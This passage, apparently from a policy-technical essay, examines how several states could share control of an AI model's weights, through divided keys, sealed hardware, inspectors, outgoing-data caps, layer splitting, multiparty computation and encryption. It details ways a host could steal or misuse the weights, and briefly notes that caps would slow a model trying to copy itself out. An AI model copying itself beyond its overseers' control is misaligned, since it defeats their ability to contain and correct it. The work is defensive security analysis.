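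More recently, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could verify each other's compliance with rules about AI computation in data centres within a few years, if they made a serious effort. One scheme would install special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and build another data centre, with equipment both sides had checked, where sensitive computations could run without revealing their contents.

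Harack and colleagues also rate agreements to pool resources as verifiable today, because members of a shared institution naturally get information about what it is doing. They acknowledge that most past examples involved fairly low stakes. Their conclusion is more convincing for the use of a joint budget or a cluster's computing time than for secret copying, because copying uses almost nothing the other members could count.

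### Copying the weights and misusing them in place

A host that copies the weights can run the model without the safety filters, the permits or the other members' votes. A host that misuses the model in place must still use the approved program on the approved machines, so the filters apply, the number of chips limits how much work the model can do, and the use should end when the permit expires. Attestation does not prevent misuse in place, because the hardware is working as intended. For example, a genuine, fully protected GPU will process requests that a defence ministry sends through borrowed hospital accounts.

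Guarding against misuse therefore requires different measures. The approved program could send every member a signed daily count of requests, which would show a sudden increase without revealing patients' records. Another member state could run the service that issues user accounts. For especially sensitive work, the members could approve each program before it runs.

A pilot in about 2024 tried that last approach. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute jointly approved a test on a protected H100. The small, public GPT-2 stood in for a confidential model, and five rows of a biology dataset for secret test questions. Each side reviewed and signed the code without seeing the other's data, and the protected machine shut down and removed its remaining data afterwards. The process took 28 minutes,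 including just over one minute of computing, which is fast enough for a safety evaluation but too slow for individual hospital queries.

Trask and colleagues wrote that the design did not require anyone to trust the cloud provider. The later attacks weaken that claim when the provider is willing to tamper with its own servers.

If a host openly seized the data centre, the harm to the other members would depend on whether the hardware protection held. If it held and the permit lasted three months, the host could misuse the model for up to three months. If the host broke the protection, it would have the weights permanently. The other members should plan for permanent access, since they could not confirm that the protection had held.

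### Sealed rooms and foreign inspectors

An interposer has to be physically installed, so the most direct defence is to stop anyone from opening a server undetected. The members could put the machines in a sealed enclosure with cameras, numbered seals and sensors that detect movement, light or a change in pressure. Harack and colleagues consider enclosures that could hold anything from a single device to a whole facility. Officials from several states should inspect the machines before the quorum releases a key, because a host planning to use an interposer would want it in place by then.

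Repairs are the main difficulty. Based on Meta's figures for Llama 3, confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about six interruptions a day on 16,000 GPUs. At that rate, a site with 512 chips would have one about every five days, while a cluster of 100,000 would have about 38 a day. Not every fault requires a technician to open a machine. A small site could include spare servers and leave broken ones sealed until a monthly visit. Leaving them sealed would be much harder in a large training cluster, where technicians and parts would come and go constantly, giving a host many chances to interfere.

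Resident inspectors from other member states could watch the repairs. They should work in pairs drawn from governments that do not usually cooperate, and nobody, including the host's technicians, should enter alone. According to AI Frontiers, the US National Security Agency adopted a similar rule after Edward Snowden's leaks, requiring two authorised people to approve sensitive tasks.

Inspectors can force a host to act openly, although they could not hold off soldiers any better than the lone American sentry who guarded nuclear weapons in Europe. If the host expels them or locks them out, the other governments know within hours that they should stop renewing permits and treat the weights as stolen. Secret theft would give them no such warning. But inspectors could also be spies, and each additional nationality in the building gives another intelligence service a chance to steal the weights.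 Inspectors should therefore be able to see the enclosure but not log in to the machines.

### Limits on outgoing data

A model's answers are tiny compared with its weights, which makes theft over a network easier to detect. Over an ordinary 10-gigabit connection, a thief could send 2 terabytes in 27 minutes. But a service that gives a million answers a day, averaging 4 kilobytes each, sends out only 4 gigabytes. If the members capped outgoing traffic at 8 gigabytes a day, a thief using only the remaining 4 gigabytes would need 500 days to send the full weights, or 125 days to send a four-bit version.

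The device that enforces the cap should be simple and separate from the AI servers, and inspectors from other states should seal it. It would protect against hackers and dishonest staff, and it would slow a model that tried to copy itself out of the data centre. Hastings-Woodhouse raises this last danger even for models still in training. Training sites that exchange large files with each other could not use such a low cap.

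A host can bypass the network by carrying out a drive, so a cap is useful only alongside searches at the door and control over the machines' storage ports. A cap also doesn't stop users from learning about the model through its answers. Nevo told AI Frontiers in 2025 that there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody could extract its weights, whereas owners of cryptographic keys can use them 100 million times without revealing them. Researchers had already recovered part of an OpenAI model by sending it queries. Someone can also train an imitation on a model's answers, a technique called distillation, without obtaining the original weights.

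### Spreading the model over several countries

The members could split each replica across several countries. If three states each ran a third of the model's layers, a host that seized its own site would get only a third of the weights and would have to retrain the rest or steal them from two foreign data centres. This would be a much stronger safeguard against theft than placing a complete replica in each country. Complete replicas would make it harder for one host to cut off the others, but they would let each of the three governments copy all the weights.

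This arrangement would make the model slower and less reliable, because intermediate results would have to cross borders for every word it produced, and any of the three states could stop it by disconnecting its site. Training across distant sites is harder still, because the sites have to keep exchanging updates. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to do it with little loss of efficiency. They assume this to be cautious, since regulators would then have to watch small data centres as well as large ones, but efficient training across sites would help a joint project.

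### Erasing the weights on alarm

Plaintext weights in working memory are easier to destroy than a nuclear warhead or a key in an HSM, because HBM and host memory lose their contents without power. An alarm on the enclosure could trigger an immediate overwrite and then a power cut. The overwrite comes first because memory chips can retain data briefly after losing power. The power cut would also lock any encrypted local disks.

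A false alarm would do limited damage because the members would still have their sealed checkpoints. The site would lose some hours of service, plus the time the states took to inspect the machines and release the key again. The states should not automate that second release, because a host could then trigger an alarm, tamper with the machines during the confusion and receive the key automatically.

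The host controls the electricity and the cables, so the alarm needs its own battery inside the enclosure and must work without waiting for a command from abroad. The machines could also erase the weights if they went a day without a signed message from enough member states. This would let the host shut down the service by cutting the connection, but it can already do that by turning off the power. Erasure works only on machines that still follow the project's rules, so if the host had earlier obtained the data key with forged attestation, its own copy of the weights would remain on a computer with no alarm.

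## Running a model that no state holds in full

With a divided key, the states consent when they decrypt the weights, and after that they rely on hardware in the host's building. They could instead divide the running model, so that it produces answers only when several states take part in the calculation. No data centre would then hold a complete copy, and a state could withdraw its consent by switching off its own machines.

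Officials could not review every request to a service that answers a million a day, so each state's machines would help run the model automatically while a permit was valid. A state that changed its mind could still stop the model within seconds, even if the permit had months left and the host had disabled the checks on its own chips.

### Giving each state some of the layers

A large language model consists of layers, often about a hundred, that run one after another. Each layer takes a list of numbers, called activations, and passes a new list to the next. Suppose three states each hold a third of the layers. The first state turns the user's text into activations, the second continues the calculation, and the third produces a token (a word or part of one). The token then goes back to the first state, which starts on the next token.

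Martic, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind studied this method, called model splitting, as a way to share control (*Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting*, 2018). They describe how two parties, Alice and Bob, could also train a model this way. Alice runs the first layer and sends the activations to Bob. Bob runs the other layers, measures the error, corrects his layers and sends Alice what she needs to correct hers. Neither can train or use the model without the other.

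Splitting the model adds delays but almost no arithmetic. If each border crossing takes a twentieth of a second, three crossings per token limit a user to fewer than seven tokens a second, though the sites can serve many users at once. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar speed, up to six tokens a second, for a 70-billion-weight model on Petals, a network that spreads a model over many people's computers.

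Each state can read its own layers and the activations that reach it. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reports that attackers have reconstructed users' inputs from activations in split models, so splitting a hospital's model among three countries could expose patients' records to three governments. A state with only the middle layers also cannot easily tell what it is helping the model to do.

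### How much retraining replaces a missing part

A state that holds some of the layers could try to train replacements for the rest. Martic and colleagues asked how much training this would take if the attacker had all the training data and every weight except the missing ones. They trained a model, reset one layer or block of layers to random numbers, and measured how much training it took to restore the model's performance, as a fraction of the original training. A result of 0 would mean that the missing part offered no protection, and 1 would mean that restoring the model took as much training as starting from scratch.

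The experiments covered two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet50, trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. They also covered two game-playing systems on Atari games and a third on 28 levels of DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional environments. In many of these settings, including both image classifiers, recovering full performance took about 40% of the original training computation. Recovering most of the performance often took much less.

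The number of missing parameters made little difference. Wider and narrower versions of AlexNet, which differed about tenfold in parameter count, showed no significant difference in the relative compute needed to complete them. The type of model and the position of the missing layer mattered more. In one of the Atari systems, the early layers were harder to replace than the later ones. Game-playing systems were harder to complete than image classifiers, because a system with a missing layer rarely reaches the game situations it needs to learn from. Retraining became much easier when the researchers had a record of the trained system's past games. A joint project that trained its model by reinforcement learning would therefore have to guard its records of successful attempts as well as the layers.

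Martic and colleagues removed whole layers. They expected a model missing some parameters from every layer to be easy to complete, because dropout, a common training method, makes models tolerant of such gaps. A project should therefore give each state whole layers instead of a slice of every layer.

The 40% figure is weak evidence about today's models. AlexNet has eight layers and tens of millions of parameters, while a large language model may have a trillion parameters. Language models also use skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. ResNet50 has these connections too, and it needed a much smaller share of its original training than AlexNet did to recover half or 80% of its performance. On the other hand, the tests removed only one layer or block at a time. A state that lacked two thirds of the layers might have to repeat most of the training.

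The researchers acknowledged that real attackers would also have better methods than the four tested. In a split model, whoever holds the parts next to a missing one can see what goes into it and what comes out. If they recorded enough of both, they could train a replacement to imitate the missing part directly, which might cost far less than learning the task again. Even 40% of the training cost, or about $2.6 billion for a $6.6 billion run, might not deter a government.

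### Splitting under an m-of-n rule

If each layer exists in only one place, any holder can veto the model's use, and a breakdown at any site stops the model. Nine sites that each worked 99% of the time would all be working at the same time only 91% of the time. The states can keep the model running by storing copies of layers at several sites, but copies also make the full model easier to assemble.

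Suppose the nine states cut the model into nine pieces and gave each piece to four states. Any six states could then run it, because only five states lack any given piece. But some groups of three could run it too. To stop every group of five, the states would need 126 pieces, with each state holding 56, just as the padlock scheme needed 126 locks. Each group of five would then lack exactly one piece, less than 1% of the model.

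That would be enough if the pieces were parts of a key, but a model may work tolerably with a small part missing. Martic and colleagues found that small missing parts could be as hard to replace as large ones, but their models had far fewer layers. In a model with a hundred or more layers, a single layer usually changes the activations only slightly, so five states could probably retrain the missing piece easily or even leave it out. Splitting therefore works better when there are only a few states and all must take part than it does under a six-of-nine rule.

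### Multiplying numbers that nobody sees

Secure multiparty computation can keep every weight secret from every state. In one common form, the states split each number into random parts that add up to it, and each state holds one part. To add two secret numbers, each state adds its own parts. Multiplication is harder because it requires products such as state A's part of the weight times state B's part of the input, and no state has both.

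Donald Beaver published a solution in 1991 that uses masks, which are random numbers prepared in advance. Suppose three states want to multiply a weight of 7 by an input of 12, working modulo 97 as in earlier examples. They already hold parts of two masks, 30 and 50, and parts of the masks' product, which is 45 modulo 97. No state knows any of these totals.

| Number | State A | State B | State C | Total modulo 97 |
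|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 20 | 50 | 34 | 7 |
| Input | 81 | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| Mask for the weight | 11 | 60 | 56 | 30 |
| Mask for the input | 90 | 33 | 24 | 50 |
| Product of the masks | 8 | 69 | 65 | 45 |
| Result | 43 | 37 | 4 | 84 |

They calculate the result as follows:

1. Each state subtracts its part of the weight's mask from its part of the weight and publishes the difference. The differences are 9, 87 and 75, which add up to 74.
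2. The states do the same for the input and publish 88, 79 and 86, which add up to 59.
3. Each state multiplies its part of the input's mask by 74 and its part of the weight's mask by 59, then adds both results to its part of the masks' product. State A also adds 74 × 59.

The new parts add up to 84, which is 7 × 12. This works because the weight is 30 + 74 and the input is 50 + 59, so their product is 30 × 50 + 74 × 50 + 59 × 30 + 74 × 59. The published numbers reveal nothing about the weight or the input as long as the masks are random and the states don't reuse them.

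Whoever creates the masks could add them to the published numbers and read the weights. Many of the fastest systems have a dealer create the masks, but states that don't trust each other would have to create them jointly, which takes longer.

These additive parts require every participant. To let any six of nine states run the model, the project could store each weight as Shamir shares. Each of the six would multiply its share by its Lagrange coefficient. The results add up to the weight, so the states could then continue as above. If one of them stopped, the others could bring in another state and repeat the interrupted step, provided the new group had its own masks.

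Some systems multiply Shamir shares directly, but this doubles the degree of the polynomial. A six-of-nine rule uses polynomials of degree five, so the product would have degree ten and the states would need 11 points to recover it. Nine states can use this method only for thresholds up to five.

Nine is a manageable number of participants. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) tested its protocols with 11, 21, 31 and 63 parties. Adding participants slows inference, however. In *Federated Inference* (2026), going from two parties to four raised the time for one small model from 0.47 to 1.8 seconds, even without network delays.

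The participants learn the model's general design and the length of each request, but not the weights or the text. Because they can't see the text, they don't know what they are consenting to. In *FuseFSS*, Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) acknowledge that private computation can make abuse harder to detect, and suggest controlling who has access, limiting the number of requests and checking answers when an authorised service reveals them. The states could also run a safety filter inside the joint computation, though this would require extra processing.

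### Minutes or hours for each token

Das and colleagues reviewed 62 systems for running language models and similar networks under cryptographic protection. They compiled published measurements for models with 7 to 13 billion weights and made projections for larger ones. The table shows the time and network traffic for each token.

| System | Participants | Measured, 7–13 billion weights | Projected, 70 billion | Projected, 405 billion |
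|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | Two and a dealer | 23–38 seconds, 12–19 GB | 115 seconds, 58 GB | 384 seconds, 188 GB |
| PUMA | Three | 164 seconds, 2.1 GB | 27 minutes, 21 GB | 2.6 hours, 119 GB |
| BumbleBee | Two | 832 seconds, 5.6 GB | 2.3 hours, 18 GB | 13 hours, 43 GB |

An unprotected model with 70 billion weights takes tens of milliseconds per token. At the projected speeds for 405 billion weights, a 500-token answer would take more than two days with SIGMA and about nine months with BumbleBee. SIGMA's times exclude preparation, which uses 255 to 419 gigabytes of single-use keys for each query. PUMA's time excludes processing the prompt, which may explain why *From Models to Services* (2026) gives a higher figure, about five minutes per token.

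Newer software is faster, but not by enough. Ma and colleagues sped up SIGMA's approach by 24% to 50%. Their system took 5.1 seconds to process 128 tokens with GPT-Neo, a small language model. To do this, the two servers exchanged 3.9 gigabytes of data and used 66 gigabytes of single-use keys. Excluding one model with a sparser design, the largest model that any of the 62 systems has run under full cryptographic protection has 13 billion weights, a record set in 2024.

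These figures probably understate the overhead for a joint project. In many two-party systems, the company that owns the model can read the weights and hides them only from the customer. *FuseFSS* treats the weights as public by default. Hiding them from everyone takes more work. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) reports that a small model for drug research needed 41.5 megabytes of traffic per prediction when the drug, the protein and the weights were all secret. Keeping only the drug secret, and redesigning the model to exploit this, cut the traffic to 0.5 megabytes.

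Distance adds to the delay, because the participants exchange messages many times for each token. Ma and colleagues measured 3 seconds to run BERT-large, an older language model, with both servers' chips close together. They estimated 23 seconds over a slower connection with a delay of 4 milliseconds. Messages between continents take far longer than 4 milliseconds.

Another gap is that only four of the 62 systems defend against participants that cheat, for example by sending false numbers. Fifty-five assume that participants follow the protocol and only try to learn secrets from what they see. Governments that distrust one another would need the stronger protection, which requires more computation.

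### Calculating on encrypted weights

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted numbers and obtain an encrypted answer. A host could run the model on encrypted weights, and any six of the nine states could jointly decrypt each answer. But as *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) explains, a system can encrypt either the weights or the user's queries, and some of the best recent results concern queries. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026), Fan, Chen and colleagues took 366 seconds to process a 128-token prompt with an 8-billion-weight model on one H100, compared with 1,652 seconds for an earlier design. The weights were readable throughout, and encrypting them too would make each multiplication slower. NEXUS, another system in the review by Das and colleagues, takes 52 seconds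 per token if it handles 32 queries together, but about 28 minutes for a single query. *Cachemir* (2026) handles text generation with models of up to 8 billion weights. *TurboFHE* (2026) spreads the work over several GPUs but still describes homomorphic encryption as demanding in computation and memory.

As with plain ElGamal, a host could disguise what it wants the quorum to decrypt, for instance by presenting an encrypted weight as an answer. The states would need a proof that the host had done the right calculation, or a second site that repeated it.

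### Training weights that nobody assembles

Training a model under homomorphic encryption or secure multiparty computation is even less practical than running a finished one that way, since training repeats the calculation over trillions of tokens. Splitting the model's layers between states is fast enough for training, but a thief can steal the first state's layers this month and the second state's next month, then join them.

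Long and colleagues at Pluralis Research propose a way to make such pieces incompatible. They want volunteers to train a model together and share the income from it, which works only if nobody can leave with a complete copy. Each participant holds one stage, a block of consecutive layers. Without further protection, someone could keep leaving and rejoining under new names until they had collected every stage.

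The method regularly changes neighbouring stages in ways that cancel out. Suppose one stage multiplies its input by 6 and the next multiplies by 5, for a product of 30. The participants double the first number and halve the second, which gives 12 and 2.5. Later they multiply the first by 4 and divide the second by 4, which gives 48 and 0.625. The product is still 30. But a thief who stole the first stage at the beginning and the second at the end would get 6 × 0.625, or 3.75, instead of 30.

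In a real model, the participants use a random matrix instead of a single number. For Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights, the matrix is 2,048 by 2,048. One participant multiplies the matrix into the weights at the end of its stage, its neighbour multiplies the inverse into the weights at the start of the next, and both then delete it. A thief must collect all the stages within three consecutive periods, or 90 seconds if the matrices change every 30 seconds. This resembles refreshing key shares, except that here the thief gets useful weights from every stage.

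The changes add little overhead. With a change every 30 seconds, the model took 3% longer to run and used 0.1% more network traffic and 10% more GPU memory. With a change every 100 steps, training took 1.6% longer. After 10,000 changes, two small language models performed almost exactly as before, although models with lower-precision weights needed a high-precision copy on disk to prevent rounding errors from building up. Training also needs a compatible optimizer. The tests used Muon because the more common Adam keeps records that the participants cannot transform correctly.

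Long and colleagues also tried to repair a model made from mismatched stages. Restoring it to a moderate level of performance took at least 60% of the computing needed to reach that level from scratch. But they had mismatched every layer with the next. If three states each held a third of the layers, a thief with all three parts from different dates would have only two mismatched joins. Each join would involve a single unknown matrix, and learning two matrices would probably take much less computing.

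A thief might also calculate the matrix directly by recording the activations for the same text before and after the changes. Long and colleagues consider this impractical and easy to prevent among volunteers. But a member state with its own user accounts could submit the same text before and after, and record what reached its machines each time.

The method's assumptions about collusion also fit volunteers better than governments. It assumes most participants are honest and any attacker controls a tiny fraction of the machines, which the system assigns to stages at random. Suppose the model has 30 stages with ten copies of each, and one of nine states supplies a ninth of the machines. Under the researchers' formula, that state would have a 41% chance of holding every stage at some point during any three consecutive periods. A joint project should therefore assign each state permanently to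 particular stages. Even then, the changes offer no protection if the holders of all the stages collude, since they can copy matching versions at the same moment.

If a state left with the only current copy of its stage, the others would lose that part of the model. To prevent this, each state could regularly encrypt its stage under the project's public key and send copies to the others, with all the copies taken at the same moment. Six states could then recover the whole model after a breakdown, but they could also assemble it in secret, so the key quorum would again determine how many states would have to collude to get the model.

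The published experiments ran on single machines and used models of up to about 1.5 billion weights. Das and colleagues report that attackers have recovered weights from a different scheme, which hid them by shuffling. Independent cryptographers should therefore study the Pluralis method before a treaty relies on it. Long and colleagues warn that nobody can inspect weights that are never assembled in one place. That would hinder thieves, but also safety researchers and accident investigators.

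### Progress since 2024

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a survey of research gaps, found a "relatively small amount of prior work" on splitting models to share control. It estimated that homomorphic encryption and secure multiparty computation make computation about 100 times slower, and it described shared control through secure hardware as hypothetical.

Hardware has advanced the most since then. The pilot by Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute showed that a company and a government body can enforce joint control of an evaluation, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). But the pilot used a small model and took place before the attacks on attestation.

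The Pluralis work adds substantially to research on splitting, but it has the limits described above. There has been much more research on cryptographic methods, most of it aimed at protecting customers' prompts rather than dividing control among owners. Das and colleagues now estimate that these methods slow a 70-billion-weight model by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000, far more than the 2024 estimate, which drew on work with earlier neural networks. So the survey's judgement still holds for a joint project with a large model, except that secure hardware has moved from an idea to small trials.

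### Comparison with a divided key

The table compares the methods for a large model. It assumes that a divided key releases the weights only to machines with confidential computing.

| Method | Speed | What a host could copy | If a member stops cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided key | Nearly normal | All the weights, if it defeats the hardware | The model runs until its permit expires |
| Splitting by layers | A few tokens a second for each user | Its own layers | The model stops unless another state has those layers |
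| Splitting with changing matrices | About 3% slower than splitting | Its own layers, in a form that soon stops matching the others | The same |
| Secure multiparty computation | Minutes to hours per token | Nothing useful without a quorum | Another state can step in if the weights are stored as Shamir shares |
| Homomorphic encryption | Minutes to hours per token | Encrypted weights | Any six other states can decrypt the answers |

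For a model that serves the public, only the divided key and splitting the model are fast enough. The states can also combine them by sealing each third of the model separately and releasing it only to protected machines, with each third in a different country. If each host had an independent 10% chance of defeating its hardware, there would be a 0.1% chance that all three parts leaked. With three complete replicas, there would be a 27% chance that at least one leaked. These figures ignore the possibility that a thief could use retraining to make do with two parts. Splitting also makes the model less reliable, because all three sites must be working at once. If each site worked 99% of the time, the model would be available 97% of the time.

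A project might accept that drawback for a model whose theft would be especially dangerous, and use a divided key alone for ordinary services. Secure multiparty computation could protect small models that do not need to answer quickly, such as a classifier that checks a few hundred sensitive documents overnight.

The states could also protect only part of a large model cryptographically. Das and colleagues mention a system called FLUTE that handles a 70-billion-weight model with partial encryption, though they don't count it towards the record because the protection is weaker. A joint project could keep a few layers as secret shares and run the rest normally, so that every token would still need a quorum. The host could copy everything else, so security would depend on how easily it could retrain those few layers. Martic and colleagues suggested designing models so that missing parts are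 hard to replace. Before relying on such a design, the states should pay independent teams to try to replace the missing layers of a large test model, with every advantage a host would have, including recordings of the activations entering and leaving those layers.
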